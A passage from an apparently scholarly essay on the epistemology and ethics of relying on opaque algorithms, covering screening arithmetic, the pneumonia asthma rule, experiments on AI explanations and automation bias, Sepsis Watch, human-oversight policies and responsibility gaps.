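*The Allure of Simplicity* describes this as a consistency argument that models should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. That standard is demanding, because the best evidence for a drug comes from randomised trials that measure what happens to patients, whereas many models have only matched the labels in old records. Even a more accurate diagnosis may leave patients no healthier, for instance if there is no treatment. London himself wants trials of models in practice and would restrict each model to the tasks on which it has proved accurate. The comparison with aspirin therefore does not support relying on a model that lacks such evidence.

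Véliz and colleagues add that aspirin's mechanism stays the same, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. How an algorithm works also depends on the people who build it. A hospital can often choose a model that is easier to understand, an option nobody had with aspirin in 1950.

### What an accuracy figure tells a patient

One can learn a great deal about an output without explaining it. Suppose a test detects 90% of the people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of those who do not (its specificity). If 1% of the people screened have the disease, then 100 out of 10,000 have it, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 healthy people, or 5%. So only 90 of the 585 positive results, about 15%, are correct.

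| Share of people with the disease | True alarms per 10,000 people | False alarms per 10,000 people | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |

The calculation is the same whether the test is a chemical reaction or a neural network. By the same calculation, if a second test of equal quality makes its mistakes independently of the first, a second alarm raises the probability of disease from 15% to 77%. Two models trained on the same records may well share their mistakes, in which case the second alarm raises the probability much less.

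The example also causes trouble for reliabilism. At 1% prevalence the test's results are right 95% of the time, so it seems to be a reliable process, but anyone who believes an alarm will usually be wrong. The process that has to be reliable is narrower, such as this test's alarms among people like this patient. Philosophers call the question of how narrowly to describe a process the generality problem, and they have never agreed on an answer. An opaque model makes this a practical problem, because a doctor who doesn't know what information the model uses can't easily tell which patients are relevantly alike.

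Whether a 15% chance of disease is enough to act on depends on the action. Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a claim that is false or rejecting one that is true. The philosopher Heather Douglas has argued that values must help to decide how much evidence is enough, since some mistakes are much worse than others. In a simple case, acting makes sense if

p > H / (H + B)

Here p is the probability that the patient has the disease, B is the benefit of acting if she has it, and H is the harm of acting if she does not. For a follow-up scan, the benefit might be 19 times the harm, so any probability above 5% justifies the scan, and one alarm is enough. If an operation's harm to a healthy person is four times its benefit to a sick one, the probability has to exceed 80%, which even two independent alarms do not reach.

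An opaque system can make such a trade-off without anyone noticing. Véliz and colleagues imagine one that recommends chemotherapy. The patient and her doctor cannot tell whether the recommendation assumes that she would accept more pain for a longer life. Durán and Jongsma blame this kind of problem on the lack of choice, not on opacity, and suggest that systems rank several treatments and that patients also hear about risks and side effects. That would help, but a ranking by expected survival already puts length of life ahead of comfort, and the patient needs to know this before she uses it.

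### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s an American project tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed. The models estimated each patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which has the same form as the two-feature loan formula. (AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.) The researchers nevertheless decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients.

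According to Caruana, Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), the reason was that another system, which produced readable rules, had learned from the same kind of records that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other patients. If a hospital had relied on the rule to send asthmatics home, it would have withdrawn the care that lowered their risk.

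Testing the network on more records of the same kind would not have revealed the danger, because the asthmatics in those records had also received intensive care. Learning the rule would have made the network look more accurate.

The researchers knew several ways to correct how a neural network handled asthma, but they worried because they could not tell what else it had learned. It might, for example, have rated pregnant women as low-risk because they, like asthma patients, received prompt care. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could change the weight by hand.

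London replies that the model was right about a different question, namely who is likely to die given the usual care. Caruana accepts the distinction. In the slides for his 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, he says a pneumonia model with the same pattern is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. London's remedy is to test each model on the exact decision it will inform. A trial could have exposed the asthma rule, but only by sending some asthmatics home and seeing more of them fall dangerously ill, whereas the readable rules exposed it before anyone was at risk.

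This also led to little or no loss of accuracy in the end. By 2015 Caruana and colleagues had a readable model that adds up a risk curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. On 4,352 test patients it did slightly better than the less readable methods they tried. But how useful a readable model is depends on what its readers know. The 2015 model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and Caruana and colleagues could only suspect that faster or more aggressive treatment was the reason.

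### When the people change

A track record also comes from a particular time and place. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that correctly learns to expect severe cancer in a postcode with a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later, the model may go on expecting severe cancer there, and some patients will have surgery they do not need. Nobody is likely to notice, because once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can observe whether it would have been harmless. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal the mistake.

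Some medical systems have performed worse than expected in new places. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a widely used commercial warning system for sepsis on about 38,000 hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.63, whereas its developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Different definitions of sepsis may explain some of the gap, but a hospital that relied on the developer's figures would have been misled either way. Durán describes a similar problem with IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose recommendations often failed to match those of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark. He concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally.

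### The link between a model and the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that a model's complexity and opacity limit what scientists can learn from it less than a lack of evidence linking it to the phenomenon it is meant to represent. She calls this lack link uncertainty. A network that classifies photographs of skin lesions can help dermatologists understand skin cancer, because independent research connects the appearance of a lesion with disease. A network that supposedly detected sexual orientation from photographs of faces had much weaker support, and may have been responding to grooming or pose.

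Durán discusses an even worse example, a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them of people without criminal convictions. The network reached an AUC of 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that it classified about 95% of faces correctly, but AUC does not measure accuracy. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently found some real difference between the two original sets of photographs.

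The difference may have had nothing to do with crime. Critics pointed out that the two sets came from different sources and that the non-criminals looked more as if they were smiling. Durán objects that who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted theory connects these with the distance between someone's eyes. Finding out which facial measurements the network used would not supply that connection. This is a good argument against relying on explanation alone, but it also shows that Durán now requires much more than a track record. His reliability indicators include whether a model's concepts make scientific sense and whether its results survive debate among experts.

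Sullivan writes about what scientists can understand, whereas an official may rely on a prediction without understanding much. Her point still applies, because the most important evidence in the pneumonia case concerned how hospitals had treated asthmatics. But the researchers thought of asthma only because they had read the rules. Looking inside a model can show people which links they need to check.

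### Checks that one could have made

Miller and Record (2013), in *Justified Belief in a Digital Age*, hold that a belief is justified only if the believer has formed it responsibly, which includes making the inquiries that her role demands and that she could practicably make. A loan officer cannot run a clinical trial or interview the people who built her lender's model, so their account does not require her to do either. Technology changes what is practicable, so it also changes what responsibility requires. After photo-finish cameras became available, for example, a judge could no longer responsibly call a close sprint by eye.

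On this view a belief can fail to be justified for several reasons. The loan officer may not have bothered to check whether the late payments on the file belong to the applicant. She may have made every reasonable check and found that the evidence does not support a refusal. Or she may be unable to make the check she needs. Miller and Record focus mainly on how secrecy creates this last problem, and their example is personalised web search. In 2010 two people with similar backgrounds searched for "BP" during the company's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. One got news, including links about the spill, and the other got investment information. Neither could see what the search engine had left out or why.

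Being unable to check a belief does not justify it. Miller and Record think the responsible course is to suspend judgement if nothing else will settle the matter. Usually, though, something else will help. A person searching the web can consult other sources, and she is normally obliged to do so because it is easy. *Appraising Black-Boxed Technology*, which responds to such worries, is more optimistic and describes four broad kinds of reasons that people can acquire without inspecting a device's inner workings.

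The loan officer can likewise ask for the model's error rates among applicants like this one, compare the score with the file and ask the applicant about anything odd. If the supplier keeps the error rates secret, she has less reason to believe the score, however accurate it may be. She had no practicable way to get them, but the lender could have refused to buy a system on those terms. It should not be able to make its beliefs responsible by arranging for its staff to know less.

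### A proof and a prescription

Two events of October 2026 show how much the grounds for relying on an opaque system can differ. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is intractable in general. Scott Aaronson (October 2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that the proof came with a version for the proof checker Lean, which accepts a proof only if a small, well-studied program can confirm every step. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the conjecture, but they do not need to know how the model found the argument, because the proof itself contains the grounds for believing the result.

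A pilot scheme in Utah allows software from Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. No proof can show that a cream will suit a patient, so relying on the software needs another justification. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, doctors review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

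If the first 100 prescriptions contain no serious mistake, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 without one, it could be as high as 0.6%. That may be acceptable for skin creams but would be alarming for chemotherapy. Utah also made mistakes less harmful by limiting the software to a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. The weekly sample gives doctors a chance to notice if the patients or the software change. All this assumes that the doctors examine the cases and do not simply approve them.

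A credit score has no equivalent of Lean, since the only way to check a prediction of default is to wait. It could come closer to the acne software. A lender finds out within a few years whether the people it accepted repaid their loans, but it learns nothing about those it refused unless it lends to a small random sample of them. This would cost money, but it would give the lender evidence about the people it has to justify refusing.

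Relying on a border score for a rare threat is much harder to defend. If one traveller in a million is dangerous and the software is as good as the medical test above, it will flag more than 55,000 harmless people for every dangerous one. The agency would also need decades to see enough dangerous travellers to measure how many the software misses. Such a flag might justify an extra question at the desk, but hardly detention.

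### A person's word against a score

Relying on a score can wrong someone in a way that error rates do not measure. A prisoner, a borrower or an employee may know things about her own case that contradict the score, and find that nobody listens. Symons and Alvarado (2022), in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, analyse this using the philosopher Miranda Fricker's concept of epistemic injustice, which occurs when others wrongly give someone less credit as a knower or witness because of her marginal or subordinate social position.

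This harm differs from losing money or liberty, though it often accompanies such losses. It can even come with a benefit. A man who takes over a task because he assumes a woman cannot manage it may save her work and still insult her. The University of Oregon's *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms* reports that Alvarado thinks this kind of harm is possible even when an algorithm does a job better than a person would.

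Opacity makes the injustice harder to correct. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. The parole board turned him down in 2016 after COMPAS rated him high-risk. He discovered that an official had answered one of the questions about him wrongly, but he could not show how much difference the error had made because the maker of COMPAS kept the weights secret.

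Symons and Alvarado extend the idea to anyone subordinate to an institution that uses such systems, including university staff. This may stretch it too far, because it is not always unjust to prefer a measurement to someone's word. A nurse who trusts a thermometer over a patient who denies having a fever does not wrong him. The case is different when a person knows something the score leaves out and officials ignore her because they already have a score. Suppose software rates an asthmatic with pneumonia as low-risk, and she tells the doctor that last time the hospital took her straight to intensive care. She has given him a reason not to rely on the rating, even though neither of them can explain the model.

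## Do explanations improve the judgement of the people who use them?

A doctor who is given a risk score has to decide whether to follow it. An explanation improves his judgement if it leads him to follow more of the right scores without following more of the wrong ones, or to reject more wrong scores without rejecting more right ones. In many experiments, explanations have made people agree with a system more often but have rarely made them much better at noticing when it is wrong.

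### Recent trials

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to gather 1,955 results from 420 papers on how well people perform tasks with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by about a third of a standard deviation.

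The gain over people working alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the explanations may not have caused the difference, since studies with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. The result also doesn't show how the explanations worked, because someone can improve just by agreeing more often with an adviser who is better than she is, whether or not she understands the advice.

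The most encouraging recent trial involved radiologists. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each and randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, an old model by then. Radiologists who saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those working alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, made no significant difference.

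Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong advice do not support their conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the step-by-step answers and 30.6% of the bare ones. With the list of five, they followed 80%. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage of step-by-step answers remained after adjusting for this, but it was not statistically significant in the cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from more accurate advice.

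Other experiments are less encouraging. In one of the studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 37.0% of questions right alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although their confidence rose. The researchers had told them that the AI was usually right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done better by copying it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations from a language model made people follow predictions more often. Much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and accuracy hardly changed.

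*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations slightly raised the share of cases in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the experiment gives no evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

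### Agreement and accuracy

Some simple arithmetic shows why explanations can raise accuracy in one study and not in another. Suppose a question has two possible answers and an adviser is right in a share a of cases. An explanation makes people agree with the adviser more often, by an amount d, whether the advice is right or wrong. Their accuracy then changes by

d × a − d × (1 − a) = d × (2a − 1)

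If an explanation makes people agree with an adviser 5 percentage points more often, whether the advice is right or wrong, their accuracy rises by 3.4 points when the adviser is right 84% of the time, stays the same when it is right half the time, and falls by 2 points when it is right 30% of the time. Experiments that include only correct advice cannot show whether an explanation improved people's judgement or just made them more compliant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports gains from explanations, but the researchers acknowledge that they tested only correct advice, so any extra agreement counted as an improvement.

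In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that copying the AI would not help much. Online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school entrance test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when the AI showed only its answer and confidence, and 88% when it also highlighted the words that most influenced that answer.

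For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help. For the logic questions, one of the researchers had written a short argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. A plausible argument is poor evidence that an answer is right if someone can write one for any answer.

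### Clear models and biased ones

Rudin recommends using a model people can read instead of adding an explanation afterwards. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people do better with a readable model. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with the help of a linear formula. Only some of them could see the formula's weights. In most of the experiments, the formula used either two or eight facts about each flat. Those who could see the weights of the two-fact formula were best at predicting its output, but they did not follow it more closely when that would have improved their estimates.

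The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. When the researchers added a warning that the flat was unusual, the difference essentially disappeared. There was also no such difference in the one experiment where people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model.

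In a 2023 study in JAMA, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations would help clinicians recognise a biased model. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with respiratory failure, along with chest X-rays and a model's ratings of the possible causes. They had trained some of the models to be biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the areas of the X-ray that the model had relied on. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density, when the model was biased by age.

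Without a model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The Hospitalist reports that biased models reduced their accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice that such a model was using the wrong part of the image, and called the result surprising. The study was an online survey, and clinicians might rely less on a model when they can examine the patient.

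The table compares these results with those of two studies of specialists.

| People and task | Accuracy with advice alone | Accuracy with advice and explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online workers, beer reviews | 89% | 88% |
| 35 neurosurgeons, brain scans | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| 76 dermatologists, melanoma | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Hospital clinicians, ordinary model | 76% | 77% |
| Hospital clinicians, biased model | 62% | 64% |

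The neurosurgeons' gain was not statistically significant. Their figures come from *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review that rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias. The dermatologists' gain was significant, but *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 34 of them did better with explanations and 20 did worse.

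### Why people miss the mistakes

People often follow a machine even when it gives no explanation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms and were shown suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

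An explanation can make people's judgement worse if they take it as a sign of competence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that longer explanations raised people's confidence in an AI's answers without helping them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A language model can write fluently in support of a wrong answer, so a fluent explanation is weaker evidence of competence than it would be if only competent advisers could give one.

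People can also rely on a system too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors. Those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In practice, doctors may also copy a system's output less than laboratory results suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment did not differ detectably from those of doctors who had none.

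Checking also takes time. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check. Suppose a caseworker at the housing benefit office has 60 flagged claims to handle in an eight-hour day. If a proper check takes 40 minutes, she can check 12 claims and has to accept the software's flag on the other 48 unchecked. An explanation that lists the most heavily weighted features does not shorten the check, because she still has to find out whether each claimant is honest.

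Time pressure may matter less than expected once people have made their own assessment. Emely Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology specialists in 2024 and found that wrong advice led them to abandon a correct initial estimate about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

### When checking is cheap

Explanations are more useful when they make an answer easier to check than to work out. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with an AI's help. Drawing the AI's proposed route made no difference in easy mazes, which people could solve themselves. In hard mazes, the drawn route made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, because following a line is much less work than searching a large maze. Raymond Fok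 and Daniel Weld argued the same year that explanations rarely improve decisions because they rarely let people verify an answer.

Buijsman would have software flag mismatched income entries, and these pass this test. If the caseworker can compare two entries in five minutes, she can check all 60 claims in five hours. She may still refuse some honest people, but she will have looked at evidence about each of them.

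Showing people similar past cases can also help. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two studies by Chen and colleagues in which examples improved people's overall performance and highlighting important features did not. A loan officer who learns that two very similar applicants repaid their loans has some evidence about the applicant she is assessing, whereas she can learn only about the model from a list of weights.

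The evidence on logic questions is mixed. Explanations did not help in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, but in another study in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations from a language model worked better than the other kinds of help tested. A reader can in principle check a logical argument, but finding a subtle flaw may take as long as finding the answer.

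### Sepsis Watch

Most of these experiments test people working alone at a screen, but at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, nurses and doctors worked out together how to use a score that nobody could explain. The score comes from Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system that the hospital introduced in its emergency department to estimate every hour whether patients are likely to develop sepsis. A specialist nurse monitors the scores on a tablet and phones the responsible doctor about every high-risk patient, and the doctor decides whether to treat.

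Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) write in *The Human Body is a Black Box* that they did not try to explain the sepsis system's scores, partly because doctors do not fully understand sepsis, often disagree about who has it, and treat it the same way whatever the cause. Elish (2018), in *The Stakes of Uncertainty*, reports that the team distinguished between proving that a model works and proving how it works, and felt obliged to test theirs more rigorously because they could not interpret it. They tested it on the hospital's own records, registered a clinical trial in advance and appointed an outside safety board. They also designed a one-page sheet for staff with the model's test results and a warning that the model gave no reasons for high scores.

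Only about one in five high-risk alerts was correct, so doctors had good reason to ask why the system had flagged a patient. In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, the nurse Dina Sarro recalls, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." The nurses began reading each patient's chart before they phoned, a step the designers had not planned, so that they could present the whole case and answer questions.

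Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins called such efforts "repair work" in a 2020 report. The nurses had to phone doctors about patients whom the nurses had not seen. Royer (2020), in *Repairing Innovation*, notes that this reversed the usual hierarchy and caused some tension at first. Data & Society's *disruption and repair* adds that nurses used their knowledge of the team's schedules and asked doctors how they were, to gauge their mood. This took time and tact, which a hospital could easily overlook when working out the cost of the software.

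Hospital managers thought Sepsis Watch had dramatically improved care. But Elish and Watkins wondered whether the phone calls had helped more than the alerts, by keeping sepsis in doctors' minds. Most of the published account comes from people who helped build the system.

Sendak and colleagues conclude that a clinical decision must be explainable but a model's output need not be, and that getting from the output to the decision takes considerable work. When the model gave a patient a high score, the nurses looked for reasons to treat her, which were what the doctor needed. They did not discover why the model had given her that score.

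### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Governments often require a person to oversee an algorithm without providing for this kind of work. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them, since they often follow wrong advice and override right advice, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. For example, a benefits office can respond to complaints about a fraud score by pointing to the caseworker who signs each refusal, even if she almost never catches a mistake.

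Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt a system, that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the form of oversight they plan. Under his proposal, the public could then review the plan and reject it. Green does not conclude that governments should remove the caseworker.

One reply is that people can do jobs other than catching errors, such as slowing a process down or protecting the dignity of those it affects, as Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). This is true, but an office that employs a caseworker to treat people courteously should not count her as a safeguard against wrong scores. The legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that overseers are fallible and proposes institutions that distrust them and check their work, which is close to what Green wants.

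The experimental results are also less bleak than Green's first claim. In all three of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better than people alone or the AI alone, so they must have corrected some of its mistakes. Whether overseers can do this depends on the task and working conditions, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the agency, as Green does.

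The benefits office could test its oversight by slipping 100 claims it knows were wrongly flagged into the ordinary workload and counting how many its caseworkers catch. If they catch 20, and the model flags 490 honest claims in every 10,000, about 392 of those honest people would still lose their benefits after a human review. I think an office that has never run such a test should not call its review a safeguard.

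This evidence supports only part of Amoore's claim that the human in the loop is an impossible figure because that person cannot engage with what lies behind a score. Jabbour's clinicians could see from the heatmaps that the biased model was relying on bones, and many followed it anyway. Better access to the model would not have helped them unless someone had also taught them what to look for. The doctors at Duke managed without such access because they had the patient's chart and could examine her. A caseworker with eight minutes to review a fraud flag is much closer to the figure Amoore describes, but partly because of how the office has organised her work.

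## Who is answerable when no one can give the reasons?

A caseworker who has eight minutes for each fraud flag will sign some refusals that are wrong and that she cannot explain. A claimant who loses his home as a result will want somebody to answer for it. The contractor, the manager and the caseworker can each say, with some justification, that it should not be them. If all three are right, there is what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

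### Control and foresight

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from two of the usual conditions for blame, knowledge and control. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who had control. The operator can learn from it what the machine will do, so she is responsible for the results when the machine works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not.

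Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. A system that learns by trial and error also must make some errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or find a way to deal with harms for which nobody can justly be blamed.

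Matthias's argument is strongest for systems that keep learning while in use. Many scoring models stay fixed between updates, so their owners can test the same model that will score the public. They cannot foresee each mistake, but blame has never required that. In a footnote, he dismisses statistical predictions because they do not guarantee that a machine will make no errors. Yet a benefits office that knows its model's error rates can foresee that refusing every flagged claim will harm honest people, even if it cannot say which ones.

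### Four kinds of gap

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of four problems. The examples in this table apply their categories to the benefits office.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | How it could fail at a benefits office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong | Everyone who contributed to a wrongful refusal has a reasonable excuse |
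| Moral accountability | Explaining one's actions to other people | The caseworker cannot tell the claimant why she refused him |
| Public accountability | Officials explaining themselves to a body that can judge them | A contractor's analysts make the important choices, and no court or committee questions them |
| Active responsibility | Recognising and acting on a duty to prevent harm | The engineers try to improve accuracy and never ask what happens to people who are refused |

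Complex organisations produced all of these failures before they used learning systems. Opaque models make some of them worse, and so does the transfer of discretion from officials who meet the public to programmers and data analysts who do not. It matters to distinguish the failures because one remedy rarely fixes them all. A better explanation tool might help the caseworker talk to the claimant, but it would not give the engineers a sense of duty. An insurance fund could compensate the claimant without anyone having to explain anything.

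Some gaps in culpability are acceptable. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges occasionally collapse even though everybody took proper care, and that we accept this if the risk is fairly shared and as low as is feasible. Engineers have had a long time to work out what proper care means for bridges, however, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the argument assumes an answer to the hard question of what it means for AI.

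### Choosing to rely on the system

Sceptics about the gap argue that people can be responsible for things they no longer control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not steer at that moment, but she knew a seizure was possible and chose to drive. In the same way, people who deploy an unpredictable system, knowing what kinds of harm it can do, are responsible for taking that risk, even if they do not know how the system reaches its decisions.

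This seems right about the benefits office, since nobody forced it to refuse claims based on a score. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) likewise treats the decision to deploy as the first and most important point at which people need good judgement. It proposes that, by default, institutions should not use an opaque system unless it clearly improves outcomes, streamlines a process or reduces the inputs needed. The last two exceptions are too broad, since almost any automated refusal saves staff time.

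The sceptics concede that a gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. They are less convincing about who should be blamed. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* names the user as the most obvious culprit, such as the occupant of a self-driving car. But the occupant may know only what the manufacturer has told him about the risks, and a caseworker does not choose the software she uses. The epilepsy argument supports blaming whoever made an informed decision to rely on the system, and that is often someone more senior than the person using it.

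AI agents could make that person hard to find. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) observes that nothing technical prevents someone from setting up an AI that trades shares through bank accounts it controls, with no human confirming the trades. The paper suggests that where no owner can be found, the state may need ways to hold the AI itself accountable. A court could perhaps seize the money in the agent's accounts. But if victims could claim only that money, whoever launched the agent would have good reason to keep very little in the accounts.

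### Many hands and the nearest person

Even within one organisation, it can be hard to say who did what. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems. Many people contribute to each system (the problem of "many hands"), developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while refusing liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, argues that machine learning raises all four barriers.

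The problem of many hands differs from the one Matthias described. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design was also flawed. There was plenty of blame, but it was difficult to divide.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks that AI likewise leaves us with too many responsible people and not too few. He is concerned with answering for a harm, which does not require fault. A careful lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck deserves no blame, but it would be appalling if he told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what he did. Kiener extends this duty to everyone who helps to cause a harm that they were obliged to guard against, so after a crash involving a driverless lorry,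 the engineers, testers, regulators and owner may all have to answer. (Floridi's faultless responsibility spreads the duty just as widely, but its aim is to correct the result.)

Kiener's view explains why nobody at the benefits office may refuse to answer for the decision. But it requires less than a claimant may expect, because Kiener allows that a short answer such as "I did my best" can be enough when the facts are clear. Everyone involved could give the claimant such an answer, and he might still not receive his money.

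In practice, the blame often falls on whoever was closest to the failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a human operator who is blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the operator protects the system by taking the blame.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a newspaper headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but they had acted on misleading readings, and the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters.

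In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. When Elish wrote, it was still unclear what would happen to the car's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. Federal investigators later found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone and that Uber's software did not account for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing. They also criticised the company's safety management. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The outcome was not simply unjust to her, because she had neglected her job, but the people who designed that job faced no criminal penalty.

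### Why explain at all?

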